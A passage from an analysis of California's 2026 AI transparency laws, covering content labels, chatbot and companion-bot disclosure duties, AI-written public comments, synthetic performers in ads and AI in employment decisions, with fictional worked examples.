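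Notices that a device captured a piece of content have a similar weakness. According to the report, an offline camera without secure hardware cannot add provenance data that deserves high confidence, because its owner may be able to tamper with the software. California's 2028 camera rule does not require such hardware.

Even a valid record has limits, because C2PA "was not designed to determine authenticity," according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). The paper also criticizes some of the standard's supporters for overstating what it can do. AB 2713 is consistent with this limit, but viewers may mistake a record's claim that something is real for proof that it is.

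### What labels do to belief

Most experiments on AI labels have used text, which California's marking duties do not cover. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an AI model had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and others saw no label. Labeling did not significantly change how persuasive they found the message.

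In a British experiment, half of a representative sample of adults saw an article labeled as AI-generated. They thought it less accurate than the other half did, but the label had few wider effects, according to *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025). Together the two experiments suggest that a label can make people doubt a text more without making its argument less persuasive.

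Labels may work differently on images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, describes an earlier experiment in which all ten label designs led people to believe that content was AI-generated or edited. People's trust in the label varied with the design, and engagement did not change. In another experiment it describes, labels generally reduced belief in AI images, but all the images were misleading, so the experiment could not show whether labels also make people doubt a harmless AI illustration of a true story.

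A literature review by Rijsbosch and colleagues cites studies in which labels reduced belief in true claims that came with AI images and increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label. The second effect supports Senator Becker's main argument for removing the visible-label option, but it applies to platform notices too. If platforms label three of every five AI pictures, the other two may look more believable than they would if none were labeled.

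Some studies have also found that labeled posts get less engagement, which gives even honest creators a reason to decline an optional label.

Visible marks also added little in the August sample. Of 141 posts with AI-generated or computer-rendered content, 31 had a visible mark in the picture or video, and only six of those had neither a platform label nor a mention of AI in the caption. But the sample came only from platforms that add their own labels.

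Users seem to want labels, according to research that Rijsbosch and colleagues reviewed, but platforms do not always put them where people will see them. In the August sample, users had to open a post's description to find 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube. A court may have to decide whether a label one or two taps away is conspicuous enough for AB 2713.

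## When a chatbot must say that it is not human

The AI Transparency Act's marks cover images, video and audio, so they don't help people in a text chat find out whether a human is answering. AB 1609 addresses this problem in large businesses' customer service, and SB 1119 addresses it in companion chatbots that children use. SB 1159 concerns software that poses as a member of the public when dealing with a government agency.

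California has no law that makes every chatbot identify itself. It came closest in 2025 with AB 410, which would have required a bot to identify itself as a bot in its first message and to answer later questions about its identity truthfully. According to the California Legislature's *AB 410 (Wilson)*, Microsoft and CITED supported the bill, and one committee had received no timely opposition. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that the bill still stalled in another committee that August.

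### Which businesses AB 1609 covers

AB 1609 starts on January 1, 2027, and applies to a "large private business," which the final text at GovBuddy defines as one that provides goods and services to customers and has more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. Under the bill, a customer service chatbot is an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and helps current or prospective customers with the sale or delivery of goods or services.

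Two of the definitions address complaints from industry. In April a coalition led by CalChamber (2026) objected that the bill was "not even limited to paid services" and seemed to protect a Californian temporarily at school in New York. The final text covers only paid services and excludes free versions that offer a paid upgrade. It still protects that student if her account has a California address.

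### One customer's exchange

Suppose a man in Fresno buys a refrigerator from Valley Home, a fictional retailer with $2 billion in revenue, and it arrives dented. On February 2, 2027, he opens the chat window on the store's website. A chatbot named "Maya" greets him, next to a photograph of a smiling woman in a headset.

Valley Home must clearly disclose that Maya is not human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled into thinking that she is. Maya's name and photograph make that likelihood easy to show. If the chat window had a cartoon robot and the title "virtual assistant," the company could argue that it had nothing more to disclose. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit therefore overstates the duty when it writes that businesses must disclose whenever a customer is interacting with a chatbot.

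The disclosure must be in the same medium as the conversation. If someone calls and a chatbot with a natural voice answers, a notice on the website is not enough.

AB 1609 also forbids a business from representing that its chatbot is human, and this rule has no reasonable-person test. If the man asks whether Maya is a real person and the chatbot answers yes, Valley Home breaks the rule even if a notice at the top of the window says otherwise. But the chatbot may avoid the question, which AB 410 would not have allowed.

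Valley Home must let customers ask for a human through common commands or menu choices. When a customer types "agent" at 10:08, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect him by 10:23 or give him a specific appointment within one business day. Once he reaches an agent, the company must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour.

These duties apply only during regular business hours, which the law defines poorly. Those hours are when the business customarily provides customer service, but they also "include" ten hours a day over five days or eight hours a day over seven. The second part looks like a minimum, though a company that staffs its phones for six hours a day might argue that only its customary hours count.

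If Valley Home has a customer service phone number, it must post the number clearly on its website. The law does not require a company to offer a channel it did not offer on January 1, 2027. A company could therefore close its phone line in December and avoid this duty, as long as customers can promptly reach a person some other way. The 15-minute target does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail.

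### The dispute over human agents

Businesses objected mostly to having to provide people to talk to, not to disclosure. The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill, argued that automated systems often struggle with problems that need judgment or empathy, and that delays could affect people's access to medication, health care and utility accounts. CalChamber replied in June that the bill would impose significant costs on businesses, might lower service quality and could raise costs for consumers.

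Legislators made the rule much easier to meet. An earlier version gave companies five minutes to connect a customer to an agent and capped total hold time at ten minutes. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called such limits "too rigid." The final law allows more time and adds the appointment option. The drafts at CalMatters show that it also no longer requires a complaint process for customers who could not reach an agent.

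The good-faith standard, which does not apply to the disclosure duty, weakens the rule further. A company shows good faith by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so a 40-minute wait is not necessarily a violation.

AB 1609 exempts credit reporting agencies, telephone and water services that comply with certain state rules, lines meant only for employees or other businesses, and hospitals' communications about care, scheduling and billing. These exemptions apply to the whole law, including the disclosure duty, so AB 1609 does not require a hospital's scheduling chatbot to identify itself, although Zbur had cited access to health care in arguing for the bill.

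Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but the law does not define what counts as one violation. If Maya misled 1,000 customers, Valley Home could owe up to $5,000 for one violation or up to $9,995,000 for 1,000 violations, depending on how a court counted them. An earlier draft would have penalized only a "pattern or practice" of violations, but under the final text a company can be penalized for misleading one customer.

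### Which companion chatbots SB 1119 covers

SB 1119 is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to CalMatters. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) described companion chatbots as systems marketed specifically to provide emotional support, simulate friendship or romance, and fulfill social needs. CalMatters reported that OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, could be liable under the law, although few people would describe ChatGPT that way.

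OpenAI supported the bill, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools." The company and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had earlier proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. Newsom had vetoed the group's bill, AB 1064, in 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, other child-safety advocates criticized the ballot measure and wanted the Legislature to write the rules. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then paused their campaign.

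Most of SB 1119's duties start on July 1, 2027, but operators must begin determining users' ages in January. The final text at GovBuddy directs them to use age information from a device's operating system or an app store. An operator can instead give every user the protections meant for children. The previous rules applied only if an operator knew that a user was a minor, so a company could avoid them by not asking users their age.

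### The rule against claiming to be human

An operator that lets children use its chatbot must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human." This is weaker than a ban, because an operator whose chatbot tells a 13-year-old that it is a real girl in Oregon has broken the rule only if its precautions were inadequate. AB 1609 has no such qualification, so a refrigerator store faces a stricter rule on this point than a companion chatbot company.

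But SB 1119's rule covers more kinds of claims. "I missed you today" could count as a claim to have emotions, even from a chatbot that has just said it is software. The operator must also try to prevent the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

The rule has no exception for fiction. If a child asks a chatbot to play Abraham Lincoln for a history project, the chatbot will speak as a human character. A court would probably not treat obvious role-play as a claim to be human, but a cautious operator may still restrict it.

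### What operators must tell children and parents

The operator must also notify each child that the chatbot is AI and repeat the notice "periodically" during long conversations, in language that suits a child. It must do so even if the child already knows.

SB 1119 deletes the earlier notice for minors, which had to appear at least every three hours and remind the child to take a break (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 300*, 2026). The new law sets no interval, but by default it limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, so a three-hour reminder would rarely appear.

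However, the deletion has no delayed start, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement. Unless another law fills the gap, operators will have no specific duty during those months to remind minors that a chatbot is AI. They will still have to tell users of any age that it is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The deletion also removes operators' duty to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for users they know are minors. Legislators probably did not intend this gap, and they could close it with an urgency statute in the new session.

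If a child's account is linked to a parent's, the operator must tell the child that it may notify the parent about signs of risk. The final text gives operators a choice about alerting parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, although CalMatters reported that they will have to do so. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat, it must either notify the parent or help the child connect directly with a crisis line such as 988. It may notify the parent only if the accounts are linked and the notice does not risk serious harm to the child. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

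Parents can also read the operator's child safety policy on its website. The policy must describe in general terms how the operator checks ages, prevents harm and responds to a crisis. The operator does not have to publish the comprehensive risk assessment behind the policy.

Operators must also turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations by default. They may not sell children's personal information or target advertising at children based on what they reveal in a chat.

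### The child-safety audits

In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) described SB 1119 as the only law in the United States that requires companion chatbot operators to assess risks to children and undergo independent child-safety audits. An operator must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before launch if it launches a chatbot after that date. It must then have another audit every two years. It also needs an audit before a major update if its assessment shows that the update increases the risk to children.

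Before 2032, the audit requirement does not apply to operators that had less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A companion app with 2 million teenage users and $80 million in revenue would not need an audit. The requirement could exclude many companies whose only product is a companion chatbot, while covering large companies whose chatbots mostly do other things.

The auditor checks whether the operator has policies that meet the law's requirements and follows them. The report must describe how the operator tested its protections, assess its internal controls and explain any material failure to comply. The results then go to different people in different amounts:

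| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The operator | When the audit is complete |
| Summary of the main findings | The attorney general | Within 30 business days after the operator receives the report |
| High-level summary | Anyone who visits the operator's website | Within 90 days after the operator receives the report |
| Full report, with reasonable redactions | The attorney general, who must have cause to ask | Within 30 business days of the request |

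The operator writes both summaries. One of its officers must attest that the summary for the attorney general is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can use the full report in a lawsuit, even though it is confidential. The law does not expressly make the summary for the attorney general confidential, so a reporter could ask for it under the California Public Records Act. The operator would probably argue that the summary is part of the confidential report.

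An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) warned of annual "major costs", and the final law omits the requirement. A parent who wants to compare two chatbots will have to rely on the companies' own summaries.

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and the second should apply because Newsom signed AB 1405, the general law on AI auditors. The second version omits detailed rules on auditors' independence and a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), that law's own independence rules bind registered auditors, but registration is not compulsory until January 1, 2029. Operators that finish their first audits in 2028 may therefore be able to use unregistered auditors. SB 1119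 would still require these auditors to be "independent third parties" but would not define that term.

### The right to sue

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of SB 1119 and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers "actual harm," or a parent acting for the child, can sue for damages, legal fees and a court order. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

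Families can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, the default settings, the AI notice and the precautions against forbidden statements, but not over a missing audit or risk assessment, or a breach of the rules on advertising and personal data.

SB 243, the 2025 companion chatbot law, lets anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the California Legislature. That right now covers fewer duties because SB 1119 moved the specific rules for minors into a separate chapter. SB 1119 gives families more grounds to sue, but it requires them to prove more and sets no minimum award.

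Suppose the 13-year-old believes for months that she is talking to the girl in Oregon, and becomes severely distressed when she learns the truth. Under SB 1119, she could sue if the operator had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human. If a reasonable person would have been misled and the operator gave no notice, she could also sue under SB 243. A child who was deceived but suffered no serious distress or other actual harm could not sue under SB 1119.

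### AI-written public comments

SB 1159 (final text at GovBuddy) forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a human appeared before a government agency, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it. It also excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person" in open-government laws, state rulemaking, and environmental and coastal reviews. Companies and associations still count as persons and may comment.

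The Senate's April floor analysis of SB 1159 quoted the bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, on a case reported by the *Los Angeles Times*, in which at least 20,000 AI-generated comments may have convinced Southern California's air pollution authority to drop a plan to phase out gas appliances. *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*, from Cabaldon's office, added that some fake emails in such campaigns had used real residents' names. Cabaldon also said that AI-generated comments and requests were already overwhelming small local governments, according to KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026).

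The new law lets people use AI to take part as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person." A resident could ask a chatbot to write her one email to a city council, but a consultant would break the law by sending the council 5,000 AI-written emails in the names of residents who never agreed to them. The law is less clear if the consultant gets permission from all 5,000 residents, since each would be sending only one email.

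The law lets agencies look for AI with the disclosure verification tools that the AI Transparency Act requires. These might identify an AI-generated video or voice message, but developers do not have to mark text, so the tools will be of little use for emails. SB 1159 sets no penalty for impersonating a human and does not specify who enforces the ban.

### How the triggers compare

SB 1159 forbids a false claim but does not require a disclosure. The table compares the rules that require one, along with AB 410 and an older law on bots.

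| Rule | When a person must learn that it is a bot | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Older bot law | When someone would otherwise use the bot to mislead a person in order to make a sale or influence a vote | In force |
| AB 410 | In the bot's first message to anyone | Failed in 2025 |
| SB 243 | When a reasonable person "would be misled" by a companion chatbot | In force |
| AB 1609 | When a reasonable person "is likely to be misled" by a large business's customer service chatbot | Starts January 1, 2027 |
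| SB 1119 | Whenever a child uses a companion chatbot, with repeated notices in long conversations | Starts July 1, 2027 |

AB 1609's test for disclosure is slightly broader than the one in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, because a prosecutor has to show only that deception was likely. Neither test requires a company to disclose what is already obvious. But the company first judges what is obvious, and it may be wrong about some customers. If an elderly man with poor eyesight does not notice a chatbot's cartoon robot, the company may owe him no disclosure, because the test is what a reasonable person would believe.

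The test's effect will also change with people's expectations. As more people assume that any chat window is automated, companies will find it easier to argue that their chatbots mislead nobody. That argument may become harder to make about telephone calls, because a chatbot with a convincing voice can deceive even a careful caller.

AB 410's rule would have been easier to enforce because a prosecutor would have needed only the bot's first message to prove a violation. SB 1119 has a similar rule for children, but the operator first has to identify which users are children. Under AB 1609, a large company can avoid disputes over what customers believe by having its chatbot identify itself in one sentence every time.

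## When an advertisement must disclose an AI-generated performer

SB 1050 addresses the same concern in advertising, that people may mistake software for a human being. From January 1, 2027, anyone who creates and publishes an ad that prominently includes an AI-generated performer must clearly disclose this. The AI developer must already put a hidden mark in the footage, but SB 1050 requires a disclosure that the audience can see or hear. Senator Angelique Ashby wrote the bill, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored it.

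### Which performers and ads count

The final text on GovBuddy defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure, voice or representation created at least partly with generative AI. It must give "the realistic impression" of a performance by a human who is not recognizable as any identifiable person. A talking cartoon bear does not qualify because it does not realistically appear human. A lifelike figure made only with ordinary computer graphics does not qualify either.

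If the audience would recognize a real person, a different law applies. According to Technology Law, SB 1111, also by Ashby, gives people remedies against unauthorized digital replicas by adding replicas to California's right of publicity and false impersonation laws. Digital replicas are highly realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or likeness. An advertiser that copies an actor without permission cannot escape liability just by labeling the copy, because SB 1111 is not mainly a disclosure rule.

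SB 1050 does not specify who must be able to recognize the person. Most radio listeners could not identify a working voice actor by his voice, but his colleagues could, so it is unclear whether a clone of his voice counts as a synthetic performer.

The law covers only ads meant or reasonably expected to sell goods or services, which leaves out election ads. Whether it covers still pictures is uncertain. The definition of an advertisement includes the catch-all "other representation," but the ad must appear in an "advertising medium," meaning a business that distributes audio or audiovisual ads. A photograph of an AI-generated model in a printed catalog may therefore fall outside the law. If a court accepts that a still pose is a "visual performance," the law may cover the same photograph on a social network that also runs video ads.

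### A spokeswoman, a voice and a crowd

Suppose Valley Home, the fictional retailer, uses AI in three refrigerator ads in February 2027. Each ad needs a disclosure only if a synthetic performer appears "prominently" in it. The law defines that term by what the performer does.

In the first ad, an online video, an AI-generated woman opens a refrigerator and describes its features. She is prominent both because she demonstrates the product in the foreground and because she delivers the commercial message. Valley Home must disclose that she is synthetic, even if no customer would care.

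The second is a 15-second radio spot in which an AI voice reads sale prices. A performer who voices the narration or commercial message is prominent, whether on or off camera, so this ad needs a disclosure too. It would also need one if the voice accompanied a video that showed only refrigerators.

In the third, a real actor stands beside a refrigerator on a football field, with an AI-generated crowd in the seats behind him. Legislators discussed a nearly identical case. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Arts, Entertainment, Sports, and Tourism* (2026), a Motion Picture Association representative asked on June 23 whether a stadium full of people would count as prominent because it fills much of the screen. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur asked what disclosure an ad would need with a synthetic crowd but a real star, such as Jennifer Lopez.

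The size of the crowd does not matter under the final definition. If the crowd only fills the seats, Valley Home probably does not have to disclose it. But a performer is also prominent when "illustrating or reacting to" the narration or message, even in the background, so the ad needs a disclosure if the crowd cheers when the actor announces the price.

Advertisers could easily miss this rule, which *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* (Jablon and Malouf, 2026) omits from its summary of the definition. In an August alert to legislators, a coalition led by TechNet (2026) complained that the rule was "contrary to an ordinary understanding of 'prominently.'" The objection is reasonable, since few people would describe a figure clapping in the back row as prominent.

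### Wording and exceptions

A disclosure must be difficult to miss and easy to understand, and a reasonable consumer must be likely to notice, read and comprehend it in the advertisement's medium and format. The standard uses the word "read", although a radio disclosure would have to be spoken. The law does not specify type size, duration or position.

SB 1050 is stricter about wording, which must be substantially similar to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted." The second phrase would be false in the stadium ad, which has a real actor. Assemblymember Tina McKinnor suggested at the June hearing that an ad could end with "AI generated," which takes a second to say. That might not be enough, because it could refer to the scenery or the script. A social network's standard AI label may not satisfy SB 1050 for the same reason.

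The law has two main exceptions. An ad for a film, television program, video game or similar work needs no disclosure if it uses the synthetic performer in a way consistent with the work. A trailer could therefore show a synthetic performer from the film without a disclosure. The other exception covers ads that use generative AI solely to translate a human performer's words or to provide accessibility features, such as audio description for blind viewers.

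A disclosure does not excuse other deception. If an ad labels a woman as AI-generated and she says a face cream removed her wrinkles, the advertiser can still be liable for a false claim about the cream.

### Who is liable

The duty falls on any person who "create[s] and cause[s] to be published" the ad. If Valley Home makes the video itself and buys the airtime, it has done both. If an agency makes the video and Valley Home pays a station to run it, each could argue that the duty doesn't apply to it because it did only one of the two. A court would probably treat a company that commissions an ad as one of its creators, since otherwise advertisers could avoid the law by dividing up the work.

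Television stations, streaming services and online platforms do not have to check the ads they run. Their duty to act begins only when someone serves them with a court order against an ad and enough information to identify it. They must then remove the ad in California and stop taking payment for it as soon as commercially reasonable and technically feasible.

SB 1050 doesn't specify what an advertiser must know to be liable. A violation counts as a violation of California's False Advertising Law, which applies to misleading statements only if the advertiser knew or should have known that they were misleading, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026). It is unclear whether that condition also applies to the disclosure duty in SB 1050. Suppose an agency uses an AI voice and tells Valley Home that it hired an actor. Valley Home is liable if the condition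 doesn't apply, but if it does, the company has a good defense unless it had reason to be suspicious. Jablon and Malouf advise companies to keep a searchable inventory of AI-generated material and to cover it in their contracts with agencies and influencers.

The law also doesn't address ads already running on January 1. An advertiser could argue that it created and published the ad before the duty existed, though the argument would be weaker if it bought new airtime afterward.

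### Penalties and lawsuits

Public prosecutors can sue under the Unfair Competition Law for up to $2,500 per violation. A violation is also a misdemeanor, punishable by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026).

SB 1050 does not define what counts as a single violation. If Valley Home's unlabeled video ran 10,000 times, the maximum civil penalty would be $2,500 with the whole campaign counted as one violation, or $25 million with each showing counted separately. Judges must consider how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was, and what the defendant can afford, so the higher figure is unlikely for an honest mistake.

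Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money because of the violation, and they can win only a court order to stop it and the return of what they lost. A refrigerator buyer would struggle to show that she lost money because the spokeswoman in the ad was synthetic. Someone who paid $60 for a face cream because the woman in the ad had perfect skin would have a better case. If a court let that person sue on behalf of 50,000 buyers, the company might have to return up to $3 million, which helps explain why companies fear these suits.

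The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) predicted that public prosecutors would bring almost all cases under the bill. Senate appropriations staff warned of "significant to major cost pressure" on the courts if the bill led to more lawsuits.

### How New York's law differs

New York was the first state to require advertisements to disclose AI-generated performers. The table compares SB 1050 with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025).

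| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2027 | June 9, 2026 |
| Technology | Generative AI | Generative AI or "a software algorithm" |
| Background performers | Only if "prominent" | Included |
| Audio-only ads | Included | Exempt |
| Advertiser's knowledge | Not mentioned | Actual knowledge required |
| Wording | Similar to one of two phrases | Not prescribed |
| Stations and platforms | Must remove an ad after a court order | Exempt |
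| Civil penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation | $1,000 for the first violation, $5,000 for each later one |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, by people who lost money | Not mentioned |

Valley Home would have to label its AI spokeswoman in both states. It would have to label the AI radio voice only in California, and would probably have to label a silent AI crowd in the seats only in New York. New York's law is less clear about an AI voice in a video that shows no people, because the ad is not audio-only but the law covers only "audiovisual and/or visual" performances.

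Although California's law is harsher in other respects, New York's penalty for a repeated violation is twice California's maximum. Like California's law, New York's does not define a violation, and it also names no enforcer, as Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026) points out. California has an enforcement advantage because prosecutors and courts already know its false advertising rules.

A national advertiser could comply with both laws by labeling every synthetic figure and voice, including those in the background. That would be simple, but it would add labels that neither state requires.

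### The unions' case and the industry's objections

SAG-AFTRA argued that "people deserve to know who is selling to them" and that disclosure would protect performers by giving advertisers and consumers a clear choice. Shane Gusman, representing the union at the June hearing, said synthetic performers threatened jobs and might have been trained on stolen performances. *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (Governor of California, 2026) also presented the law as a protection for both performers and consumers.

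The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes a report that Lil' Miquela, a computer-generated influencer who has appeared in campaigns for Calvin Klein and Prada, makes about $73,920 per post. Tim Friedlander of the National Association of Voice Actors says a network of more than 100 radio stations replaced all its voice talent with AI.

SB 1050 does not stop advertisers from replacing actors with synthetic performers. It protects jobs only if the label discourages advertisers from using synthetic performers, either because audiences dislike them or because advertisers fear that audiences will.

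Advertisers, broadcasters and technology companies opposed the bill and won several changes. The table draws on the committee analyses, the coalition's August alert and an earlier letter from TechNet (2026) and its allies.

| Objection | What legislators did |
|---|---|
| The term "computational techniques" would cover routine editing, such as color correction | Limited the law to generative AI |
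| A label close to the performer would not suit every format | Removed the rule on placement |
| Stations and platforms could be liable for other companies' ads | Required them to act only after a court order |
| Accessibility features deceive nobody | Exempted them |
| Background figures would need labels | Added "prominently," with a broad definition |
| Short audio ads have little time for a disclosure | Exempted audio-only ads in April, but included them in June |
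| Ads that mislead nobody would need labels | Made no change |
| Businesses need 30 days to correct mistakes and a $25,000 cap on penalties | Made no change |
| Only public prosecutors should be able to sue | Made no change |

TechNet's June letter may have drawn attention to the audio exemption. TechNet complained that the draft counted voices as synthetic performers but exempted audio-only ads, and it asked legislators to delete "voice." Legislators deleted the exemption instead. Saying "this performance features a synthetic performer" takes about two seconds, more than a tenth of Valley Home's radio spot. That is a real burden, but Friedlander replies persuasively that radio and podcast listeners have no picture to help them tell whether a voice is human.

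The biggest remaining dispute is whether an ad should need a disclosure if it deceives nobody about the product. TechNet wanted the law to apply only if a synthetic performer was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. It warned that people would learn to ignore labels they saw everywhere. The Motion Picture Association argued that a rule covering harmless ads restricts more speech than necessary. After the signing, MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) quoted the ad industry's complaint about "severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech."

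Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach to artificial intelligence advertising* compares disclosure of AI-generated performers with disclosure of human actors. California does not require every ad to disclose that the people in it are actors. Advertisers use phrases such as "actor portrayal" when viewers might otherwise think they are seeing real customers, and the foundation would have limited SB 1050 to similar cases.

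The comparison works well for a voice reading refrigerator prices, since the prices are the same whoever reads them. It works less well for a face cream ad, because viewers may know that the woman is an actress and still take her skin as evidence of what the cream can do. An AI-generated face provides no such evidence. Senate staff similarly wrote that synthetic performers can be flawless in a way that is impossible in real life.

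Legislators kept the broader rule. The Assembly passed the bill 66–7 on August 31, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026), and the Senate approved the final version 40–0 the same day.

A companion bill would have set a specific rule for ads in which an AI-generated or AI-altered health care provider promotes a health product, but it died in committee on August 13, according to CalMatters' *SB 1146* (2026). An ad with a wholly invented AI doctor therefore falls under SB 1050, which requires the advertiser to disclose that the performer is synthetic but does not require it to say that no real doctor recommended the product.

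## What employers must tell workers about AI

Two of the 2026 laws require employers to tell workers about AI. Starting July 1, 2027, SB 947 requires employers to tell workers in writing if software's output was the main reason for firing or disciplining them. Starting January 1, 2027, SB 951 requires employers to disclose in layoff notices that they are replacing large numbers of workers with AI or other automation, when that is the case. Neither law requires employers to announce an AI system before using it. AB 1898 would have, but it died in committee in May.

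Both signed bills drew more opposition than the marking bills. SB 947 passed the Assembly 53–14 and the Senate 28–10, and SB 951 passed the Assembly 56–15 and the Senate 29–10.

### Relying "solely" or "primarily" on software

SB 947's author calls it the No Robo Bosses Act. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney described it as the first such law in the nation (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). Under the bill's final text, as posted on GovBuddy, an employer's duties depend on how much it relied on an automated decision system.

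| Basis for firing or disciplining an employee | What SB 947 requires |
|---|---|
| Only the software's output | The employer may not do this |
| Mainly the software's output | A human must corroborate the output, and the employer must give the employee a written notice |
| Mainly other evidence | No corroboration or notice |

The law lets employers rely mostly on AI in deciding to fire someone if a human corroborates the result. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) overstated the restriction by reporting that employers may not rely on AI for that decision.

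The law does not define "solely" or "primarily," and the employer first judges which applies. A manager who clicks "approve" on every dismissal the software recommends has probably relied solely on it. But a manager who considers both the software's score and a year of written evaluations can argue that the evaluations mattered more. If they did, the employer owes no notice, and the employee may never learn about the score.

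SB 947 partly makes up for this with a rule on proof. Once the state shows that an employer used a system in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. This gives employers a good reason to record what else they considered. The rule covers cases about sole reliance and missing corroboration, but apparently not cases about a missing notice alone. The state must also learn that the employer used a system, and an employee who received no notice probably cannot help with that.

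The law applies to employers of any size, including state and local government, but it covers the University of California only if its regents agree. Unions can waive the law in a collective bargaining agreement that provides its own protection from "algorithmic management." Employers are also exempt when they need a system to comply with federal law or contracts on defense, space or aircraft development.

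The new law's largest gap is that it does not cover independent contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1898* (2026), citing the UC Berkeley Labor Center, reports that some employers discipline and dismiss workers through software with little or no human review, particularly in warehousing, gig work and other frontline industries. The law protects a warehouse employee but not a delivery driver who works as a contractor, even if an app cuts off his account without explanation.

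### One dismissal

Suppose Valley Home, the fictional retailer, has 200 agents at a call center in Fresno. Software scores each agent from 0 to 100, based on how long their calls last and how many customers call back about the same problem. On July 6, 2027, the software gives one agent a 41 and recommends firing her.

Her manager has no other complaint about her, so if he follows the recommendation, he will be relying at least primarily on the score. Valley Home must first have a human corroborate it. The reviewer can use the data behind the score or other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, her personnel file, her work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. The law does not require the reviewer to be independent, so the manager could review the score himself.

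If he finds that the phone system logged a colleague's calls under her name, the score is wrong, and Valley Home may not use it to discipline or fire her. The company could still fire her on other grounds, such as documented absences.

If the call records are correct, the manager may stop there, because the law accepts the software's own data as corroboration. This is a serious weakness, because checking that data can expose a mixed-up file but not show whether the score measures the right thing. If the agent handles the most complicated complaints, her calls will be long, and the manager will confirm an unfair score from accurate records.

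Valley Home fires her on Friday, July 9. When it tells her, it must also give her a separate notice in plain language, by email or in another easy-to-use written form. The notice must include:

- that the company relied primarily on an automated decision system
- that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output
- how to contact a person about the decision and about her right to a description of her data
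- that the company may not retaliate against her for using her rights

She asks for the description, which must be "meaningful" and "objective" and must not identify customers or colleagues. A sentence such as "The system used 1,140 of your calls from April to June, which lasted 11 minutes on average" might satisfy the law as part of a fuller answer, while "performance data" would not. SB 947 sets no deadline for the company to reply, and it does not require Valley Home to name the software or explain how it weighed the calls. The agent may not be entitled to her score, because the law covers the data the system used and the score is its output.

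The ban on retaliation matters most to employees who keep their jobs. If Valley Home had given the agent a warning instead, it could not later have fired her for asking what data the warning was based on.

### Enforcement

The agent can complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces wage and workplace laws. The commissioner may investigate, issue a citation or sue. Public prosecutors may also sue, but SB 947 does not give the agent her own right to do so. The commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation, which might keep the agent in her job, but the law does not expressly provide for reinstatement or back pay afterward.

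The penalty is $500 per violation. If Valley Home fired her with neither corroboration nor a notice, the state could argue that the company owed $1,000. A hundred such dismissals would cost $100,000, a small amount for a retailer with $2 billion in revenue. Legal fees and punitive damages could add to this, although the clause on punitive damages is badly drafted and treats them as a kind of temporary court order.

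### Whether SB 947 answers the SB 7 veto

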